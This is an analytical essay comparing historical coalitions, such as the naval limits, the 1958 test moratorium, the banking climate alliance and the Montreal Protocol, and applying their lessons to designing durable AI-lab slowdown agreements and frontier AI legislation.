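The naval treaty's exit clause did more damage than the cheating. Any power could end the treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. One power's notice ended it for all five, so the treaty in effect depended on every member staying, even a lesser naval power such as Italy. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. It objected to the fixed ratios, which kept its navy smaller than the American and British ones. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would, as its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*.

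Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, said in a *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that the limits would bind everyone for two more years, and he offered to negotiate. But not every remaining member wanted to save the treaty. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) reported the French view that France had never liked the treaty and was content for somebody else to end it.

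The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936 that limited the size of ships but not of fleets. Japan stayed out. In November 1937, less than 11 months after the old limits expired, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The three signatories raised their limit to 45,000 tons the following year.

### A test moratorium with no inspectors

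The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, without a signed agreement, while they negotiated a permanent ban. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from the start of the talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

The Soviet Union first breached the moratorium within a week, by continuing to test. Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), declared the United States free of its obligation but kept the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and the moratorium lasted nearly three years. If Eisenhower had followed a grim trigger, the strategy of punishing any breach forever, the moratorium would have ended almost immediately.

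For much of that time, the United States was free to test. Its pledge lapsed at the end of 1959, and Eisenhower promised only to announce any new tests in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). Time reported that the Soviet government had said it would not resume testing until another country did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union later gave French testing as one of its reasons for leaving.

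The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out more than 40 tests in two months, according to *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), the text of a speech by President Kennedy. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. Kennedy explained that laboratories could not stay ready indefinitely, because good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

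The Soviet Union gained a head start because it had prepared in secret for many months, even though the tests were public. Kennedy thought the tests had not given the Soviets nuclear superiority but had produced data that could lead to large gains. An expert panel also found that the Soviets were catching up in many areas, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*.

Negotiators of the Limited Test Ban Treaty spent years arguing about small underground explosions that might pass for earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how close they came to agreeing on inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seemed open to two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

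The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. But in August 1963, less than two years after the moratorium collapsed, all three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The treaty did not cover underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections.

### Ten months from the first big bank to the last vote

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Each bank promised to set its own targets for cutting the emissions from its lending and investments to net zero by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

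Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. By 7 January the six largest American banks had all left. ESG Dive (2025) reported that the exits then spread to Canada and later elsewhere. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) attributes the first major departures to fear of lawsuits.

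The Net-Zero Banking Alliance tried to keep its members by giving them more flexibility over their climate targets in April 2025 (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), but more banks left. It suspended its work in August and closed on 3 October, after the remaining members voted to end it as a membership body.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is evidence against the view that parallel duties protect a coalition from exits. No bank's promise depended on another's, so the remaining banks could have kept all their targets after Goldman Sachs left. But membership itself had become a legal and political risk, and a bank could leave to avoid that risk while keeping its climate policy. Each departure probably also made the next less conspicuous.

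The duties partly outlasted the alliance. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reported that the alliance's guidance remains public and that Singapore's three large banks continued with their own plans. But Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target for financed emissions within three months of leaving.

### A scientific pause and an ozone treaty

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The request had no legal force, so it depended on every laboratory capable of the work choosing to comply.

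No one is known to have broken the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume under precautions that matched their risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the precautions into rules for its grant holders in June 1976. The next year, researchers in San Francisco working on the insulin gene broke the rules by using a carrier molecule before the agency had certified it. They destroyed the material, and the rules stayed in force.

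The pause was easier to keep because few laboratories had the technique, their scientists knew one another, and a meeting to decide what would happen next was already planned. Nobody had a product to sell either, and Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to restrain a large existing industry. It limits substances that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used little of these substances had ten more years to comply.

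Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only once it had been ratified by at least eleven members that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Early members therefore didn't have to cut back while most of the world carried on. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

Staying out also restricted a country's trade with members. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-members, and later rules extended the ban to products that contained them. The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members by changing how members calculated their consumption, which was production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 to a non-member had to count all 100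 against its limit instead of 70. A non-member that could prove it was following the rules could be exempted from the import bans, so the trade limits penalised outsiders for free riding rather than for refusing to sign.

Members could also tighten the cuts without unanimity. Two thirds of those voting could bind every member if they accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. One reluctant country therefore could not hold out for better terms, as it could in CoCom.

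No country has left the Montreal Protocol, though there have been breaches. In the mid-1990s Russia admitted that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. Other countries paid to help close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. Smugglers also sold CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. The long delay in detection was tolerable because the ozone layer responds over decades.

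### Facial recognition without the three giants

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies withdrew from selling facial recognition to American police. They made no agreement with one another. IBM said on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on 10 June and extended it indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell to US police departments until there was a national law.

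None of the three giants was essential, because police could immediately buy the technology from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which were already important suppliers. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive said US police had used its system for nearly a million searches.

The companies mostly kept their own promises, although these were narrower than they first appeared. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that would include facial recognition. IBM said this was consistent with its policy, which it applied to general-purpose products and mass surveillance. The specialist firms had little reason to follow the large companies, because they depended on business that the large companies could afford to lose.

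### The seven cases compared

| Case | Essential members | How easily others could detect a breach | Gain from leaving or cheating | Outside pressure | Penalty for exit | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–94 | Every country able to supply an item | Hard when exporters lied about it | Export sales | US aid at first, later US trade penalties | None for leaving; national penalties for firms that cheated | National controls and a looser successor |
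| Naval limits, 1922–36 | All five, because of the exit clause | Easy for battleships, harder for exact tonnage | A larger navy | Tight budgets for staying; Japan's navy for leaving | Others could build too | A weaker treaty without Japan |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States and Soviet Union, probably Britain | Easy for atmospheric tests, hard for preparations and small underground tests | Months of new weapons data | Fear of fallout for staying; armed forces for leaving | The others resumed testing | The 1963 ban on tests above ground |
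| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021–25 | None for the targets; perhaps the largest banks for the alliance | Exit was public, compliance harder to judge | Less legal and political risk | Climate campaigners for staying; US politicians for leaving | Some criticism | Guidance and some banks' own targets |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Every laboratory with the technique | Fairly easy once someone published | A few months' lead in research | Colleagues and funders for staying | Damage to reputation, perhaps lost funding | Safety rules from 1976 |
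| Montreal Protocol, since 1989 | The largest producers and consumers | Easy in total, slow to trace to a source | CFC sales, less valuable as substitutes improved | Public concern for staying | Loss of trade with members | The whole treaty |
| Facial recognition halt, from 2020 | Every capable vendor, including those that never stopped | Easy for announcements, harder for contracts | Police contracts | Protesters for staying; police demand for leaving | Some criticism | Partial restrictions at Amazon and Microsoft |

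### Which causes the evidence supports

The exit rules had the clearest effect. Japan's withdrawal ended the naval treaty for all five powers because the text required it, whatever the other four wanted. A different clause could have kept the limits in force among those four until they chose to change them, even if Japan had still left.

There is also good evidence that a change in outside pressure can break up a coalition whose members have no quarrel with one another. The banks left after an election and amid antitrust allegations, and several sources link their departure to one or both. Shared shocks like these make members' exits correlated. CoCom is only loosely an example of failure, because it lost its purpose when its main target disappeared, and no member walked out on the others.

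It is less certain that inspections would have kept the Soviet Union in the test moratorium. Secret preparation gave it a head start, but Khrushchev was also under pressure from the Soviet military, and the Berlin crisis gave him another reason to show strength. A government set on leaving could have refused the inspectors entry and announced its tests the same week.

It is also hard to tell how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from its trade limits. A study published by Routledge concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members. Barrett likewise contrasts Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which covered all sectors and greenhouse gases together, with weaker enforcement as a result. But DuPont, the largest CFC maker, could sell substitutes, and replacing CFCs was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, so the treaty might have attracted most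 of the same countries with weaker trade limits.

Coalitions with no formal penalty for leaving did not all fail. The naval treaty and the banking alliance ended, but the DNA pause held. The pause lasted only seven months, however, and a longer one might have failed once companies saw a market.

Seven cases are too few to give more than a rough estimate of how often coalitions end. Leaving out the facial recognition halt, which was never a joint agreement, the other six lasted a combined 103 years or so up to December 2026, and four of them ended. That is about one ending every 26 years, or a 4% chance a year. Without CoCom and the Montreal Protocol, there were three endings in 21 years, or about 14% a year. The 4% figure makes coalitions look far more durable than the earlier illustration, in which a lever with three essential members had a 27% chance of failing each year, but mostly because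 CoCom and the Montreal Protocol lasted so long.

These cases are famous and were chosen to illustrate different kinds of exit. They leave out coalitions that never formed and agreements that got little attention because everyone complied. Four of the six coalitions ended, but this sample can't show how often coalitions fail in general.

### What carries over to AI

AI develops too quickly for the older timetables to fit well. Japan had to give two years' notice, about half the time it later took to build the battleship *Yamato*. Two years would cover several generations of AI models, so a lab would probably never agree to wait that long. The United States took almost eight months to respond to the Soviet tests by resuming its own atmospheric testing, which is longer than recent estimates of the whole American lead over Chinese AI models.

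Kennedy's point about idle laboratories applies only partly to AI labs. An AI lab can move chips from research to serving customers and back within days, so its equipment does not have to sit idle during a slowdown. Its researchers are harder to hold in reserve, because a competitor outside the agreement could hire them.

Frontier AI developers are few, like the laboratories in 1974, but they have far more to lose to a rival. Berg and his colleagues were giving up a few months' priority in research, whereas AI labs have committed tens of billions of dollars. Facial recognition is a closer commercial comparison, and the firms with the most at stake in it kept selling. But Clearview could build its product as a small start-up, while a new frontier lab needs an enormous number of chips. Outsiders would therefore take longer to replace the leading AI labs in a slowdown than the facial recognition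 specialists took to replace Amazon.

The Montreal Protocol's advantages are the hardest to reproduce for AI. Scientists can measure one country's CFC emissions by sampling the air in another, but no instrument can detect from a distance what a data centre is training. DuPont could make money from a safer substitute, whereas a lab that slows down has no equally profitable product to sell instead. The protocol's limits on trade with outsiders may transfer better, at least while outsiders need chips and chipmaking tools from the United States and its allies.

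The exits from the banking alliance are a warning for the White House accord of September 2026, whose duties are also parallel. If a future administration or a court made membership a liability, all six companies could have a reason to leave within weeks, as the largest American banks did.

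## Designing a lever to survive an exit

The founders of a coalition can write rules that make leaving less attractive or limit the damage when a member leaves anyway. The earlier example of five labs shows how much each rule could achieve. In that example, a lab that exercises restraint loses 7 and gives every lab, including itself, 3. With all five in the coalition, a lab gets 8 by staying and 12 by leaving.

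### Penalties for leaving

A lab that leaves saves 7 but loses the 3 it gained from its own restraint, so its net gain is 4. Any penalty above 4 therefore makes full membership stable, provided the lab is certain to incur it.

| Penalty for leaving | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | Leaves |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | Leaves |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | Stays |
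| 5, with a 70% chance of having to pay | 8 | 8.5 | Leaves |

A penalty of 3 would not prevent any exits. After the first exit, a second lab would get 6 by leaving and 5 by staying, so it would leave too. Labs would keep leaving until three members remained, as they do without a penalty.

A second exit can also happen because the first one weakens the penalty for leaving. Suppose the labs can't rely on a court, but each remaining member can take 1.25 off a leaver's payoff by refusing to share research with it. Four members can impose a penalty of 5, which is enough to deter a first exit. If one lab leaves anyway, perhaps after a takeover, only three members remain to punish the next leaver, and they can impose just 3.75. The next lab gets 5 by staying and 5.25 by leaving, so it leaves too.

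Exclusion from future deals, the penalty in Kapelko's matchmaker scheme, is weak when there are few deals to miss. If labs made one deal every ten periods instead of one per period, the lowest discount factor that keeps a lab honest would rise from 0.2 to about 0.71. Kapelko suggests that funders could subsidise the first participants until the scheme is large enough for exclusion to hurt.

### Deposits and faster detection

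A deposit is a penalty that a lab pays in advance. Each lab could give 5 to a neutral holder when it joins and lose the money if it breaks the agreement. The penalty then doesn't shrink when members leave, and nobody has to organise a boycott. A lab that could earn 6% a year on the money elsewhere would give up only 0.3 a year.

Somebody still has to decide whether a lab has broken the agreement. If forfeited deposits went to the other labs, they would have a reason to make accusations, so the money should go elsewhere, perhaps to safety research. The gain from leaving can also grow larger than the deposit. If a lab close to a breakthrough would gain 15 by leaving, a deposit of 5 would not deter it. The labs would need to agree in advance on when to increase the deposits. They would also need legal protection, since a court that found the pact illegal might order the deposit holder to return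 the money.

Secret cheating requires a larger penalty because the cheater may never be caught. The penalty must exceed 4 divided by the chance of discovery. If outside evaluators raised that chance from 40% to 80%, the smallest effective penalty would fall from just over 10 to just over 5. Evaluators would also detect cheating sooner, which makes it less tempting in a repeated game.

Evaluators who can recognise a forbidden training run will also see a good deal of the lab's confidential research. Relying on these evaluators fails if the lab cheats in a data centre they don't know about, or if it can dismiss them.

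### Getting every lab to sign

A penalty for leaving does not affect a lab that never joins. If four labs have signed, the fifth gets 12 by staying out and 8 by joining.

A minimum participation rule can change that choice. If the agreement takes effect only once all five labs have signed, a lab that refuses gets 0 instead of 12. If the agreement also includes a penalty above 4, the rule gets the labs to join and the penalty keeps them from leaving.

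An assurance contract applies the same idea to a private promise. Each signature binds only if enough others sign by a deadline. This removes the fear of going first, because no lab can end up restrained alone and losing 4. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay each signatory a small bonus if too few sign. With a bonus of 1, a lab that signs gets 8 if all the others sign and 1 if they don't. A lab that refuses gets 0 either way. If every lab understands this, all of them sign and the organiser pays nothing. If one lab would refuse on any terms, the organiser loses money, and the other four might sign only to collect the bonus.

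A very high ratification threshold can stop an agreement from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never taken effect. A high threshold also gives a lot of bargaining power to the last country needed. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after settling terms with the EU for joining the World Trade Organization.

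The last lab might also doubt that the four that had signed would give up, since they would do better to lower the threshold and carry on without that lab.

Setting the threshold at four of the five labs from the start prevents any single lab from vetoing the agreement. But each lab would prefer to be the one that stays out, so all five may wait for the others to sign. This rule makes most sense when one lab is certain to refuse.

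The labs could instead require all five to sign before the agreement starts but only four to remain for it to continue, so a later bankruptcy or takeover wouldn't end it. The naval powers did the opposite in 1922, when they let one country's notice end the treaty for all five.

Conditional commitments need similar care, because a condition that continues to apply after the start can spread an exit, as it did among the five labs with different demands described earlier. A condition that applies only at the start still protects a lab from having to go first. A promise to keep up safeguards while any three of four rivals do the same can hold even if one rival is careless, but Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety can't, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor.

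### Responding in proportion

The remaining labs can punish an exit without giving up all their restraint. Suppose labs can restrain themselves partly, with burdens and benefits falling in proportion. If one lab leaves and the other four drop to 60% of their former restraint, the leaver gets 7.2, which is less than the 8 it had as a member. The other four get 3 each, compared with 5 if they kept full restraint and 0 if they stopped entirely. Each therefore loses 2 by cutting back, but would lose 5 by stopping. This gives a lab thinking of leaving more reason to believe a threat to cut back than a threat to stop.

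In *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, Elinor Ostrom similarly found that long-lasting arrangements tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily. A light first response also allows for mistakes. Eisenhower's tolerance of the early Soviet tests, for example, kept the 1958 moratorium alive.

A proportionate response still gives up some safety, and it works badly against a fast breach. If a lab could gain a decisive lead within a month, it might accept a mild penalty in the first month and a harsher one in the second.

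### Outsiders and reluctant members

Trade limits, like those of the Montreal Protocol, reduce what an outsider gains by staying out. In the five-lab example, they would have to lower the fifth lab's payoff by more than 4. Members could refuse to sell it chips or cloud computing, or their governments could stop buying its products. But the members would lose that business too, and the limits have little effect while the coalition is small. The limits may also barely affect an outsider with its own chips. Competing labs that jointly refused to deal with a rival could face an antitrust suit, so a government would probably have to impose the limits.

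Side payments help when one member has much more to lose than the rest. Suppose restraint costs one lab 13 and the other four 7 each. The first lab would get 2 by joining the others and 12 by staying out, so it needs a payment of at least 10 to join. Its membership is worth 3 to each of the others, or 12 in total. If each pays it 2.6, the reluctant lab gets 12.4 instead of 12, and the others get 5.4 each instead of 5.

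The margin is thin, and it disappears if the lab exaggerates its costs. Other labs may also start asking for payments. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug, and a lab that paid a rival to slow down would invite the same accusation. A government could make the payment more safely, much as foreign donors helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories.

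### Overlapping levers

A government can also keep several levers in place on the assumption that some will fail. If three levers each have an independent 80% chance of lasting a year, and any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one lasts is 99.2%. If a single event has a 10% chance of ending all three, and each lever still has an 80% chance overall, that figure falls to about 90%, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared event.

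Different people should therefore control overlapping levers. A US president could loosen the rules on selling chips to China and on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same week, but the Dutch control on EUV machines would remain. The levers also have to serve the same purpose. Incident reporting, for example, couldn't replace chip export controls because it wouldn't keep chips out of China.

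Relying on several regulators duplicates work, since a company may have to satisfy each one's different definitions. Each regulator may also assume that another is watching the main danger.

### Replacing consent with law

A law can bind labs that would never have signed up voluntarily. Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that legislation was needed to require independent monitors at every company. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), campaign groups welcomed the labs' voluntary transparency but said it would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

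In the five-lab example, Congress could order all five to restrain themselves and fine any that didn't. The expected fine would still have to exceed 4, but a lab couldn't avoid it by declining to join.

Legislatures have so far required much less than a slowdown. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

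*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table combines this comparison with the laws' own terms. The coverage details for the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), and may have changed since.

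| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Main duties | How a firm might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Write an undemanding framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Register, publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Write an undemanding framework, or leave the New York market |
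| EU AI Act, in force | Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Withhold the model from the EU |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | Publish a framework and accept outside verification | Keep spending below a threshold, or choose a lenient verifier |
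| MONITOR Act, proposed | Developers of advanced models | Get approval before release | Perhaps keep the model for internal use |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier developers | Admit government evaluators, meet federal safety standards, obey any limits on capability growth | Finish risky work before the duties begin |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to replacing a voluntary slowdown. It would let a regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power goes into developing them. Government evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally, which would close a gap left by rules that apply only at release. Most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, though emergency powers to halt a dangerous model would apply almost immediately.

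Spending thresholds spare small firms but give growing firms a reason to stay just below them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that had spent $900 million on AI development in three years would have avoided the yearly audit, because the audit requirement began at $1 billion. The regulator could have raised the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them if capable models became cheaper to build.

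### Are the fines large enough?

New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines of that size may be enough to make a lab file a report, since reports cost little and its rivals have to file them too. They would do almost nothing to enforce a slowdown. By the earlier estimate, a full pause would idle $2 billion of computing power a month at OpenAI, and a $3 million fine equals about an hour of that.

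Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order could owe $10 million per violation per day, or around 15% of the value of the idle computing power. The fine alone might not deter a lab that expected to win a race. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and the threat of prison may deter executives more than a fine deters the company.

Enforcement needs staff as well as penalties. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The White House, meanwhile, is relying on pressure rather than law for one part of its accord. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

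### How legislatures reverse themselves

A law has no members who can leave, but the legislature that passed it can repeal it, and a higher legislature may override it. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years but dropped the idea. That December, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's main duties for frontier developers would also have expired after three years. If Congress hadn't renewed them, companies could have returned to voluntary promises just as the technology became more dangerous.

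Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote that draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a ban on state rules in the areas it covered. Her office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. By December, none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Supporters of state laws welcome the change, but its speed also shows how soon the position could change back.

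Lawmakers can make levers overlap by keeping state and federal duties side by side. If Congress repealed its own rules, California's could remain in place. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states would then have the information even if one state stopped enforcing its law. A federal override could still end all the state duties at once, though it wouldn't affect the EU's.

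### Would the companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. There is some evidence of this in AI. CSIS found that New York's legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to their bill in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left that requirement out.

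Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A lab can evidently support regulation and still prefer a version that suits its business.

This is a good reason to read the companies' proposals sceptically, but not to prefer voluntary pledges, since companies write all of those. Legislators can reduce the risk by using government testers or choosing the auditors themselves. The industry doesn't always get its way. Illinois, for example, has made outside evaluation compulsory.

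### Would American labs fall behind?

A law that slows only American companies could help Chinese ones. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act alongside safety rules.

That reply is convincing for reports and audits, which take little time from research. It is weaker for limits on capability growth, because the American lead may be only three months. Under the SAFE AI Act the regulator could choose the limits, so officials could start with mild ones and loosen them if Chinese labs caught up. But companies would expect this and might lobby for looser limits whenever a strong Chinese model appeared.

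### Too much power in one office

An official who can block a dangerous model can also block one made by a company the president dislikes. The US government already has some of this power. According to CSIS, it used export controls in June 2026 to stop non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal system that works like licensing under an unpublished framework. The legal research group LawAI argues that Congress should act soon because existing powers were designed for other purposes and give an affected company no due process.

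A statute can add safeguards that the current system lacks. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Commerce secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could appeal to a court.

These limits would make long-term abuse harder. But 45 days is a long time when leading labs are only a few months apart, so even a provisional order could erase much of a disfavoured company's lead. A faster hearing would reduce that risk. Requiring several officials to approve each order would also help, but then any one of them could block an order against a dangerous model.
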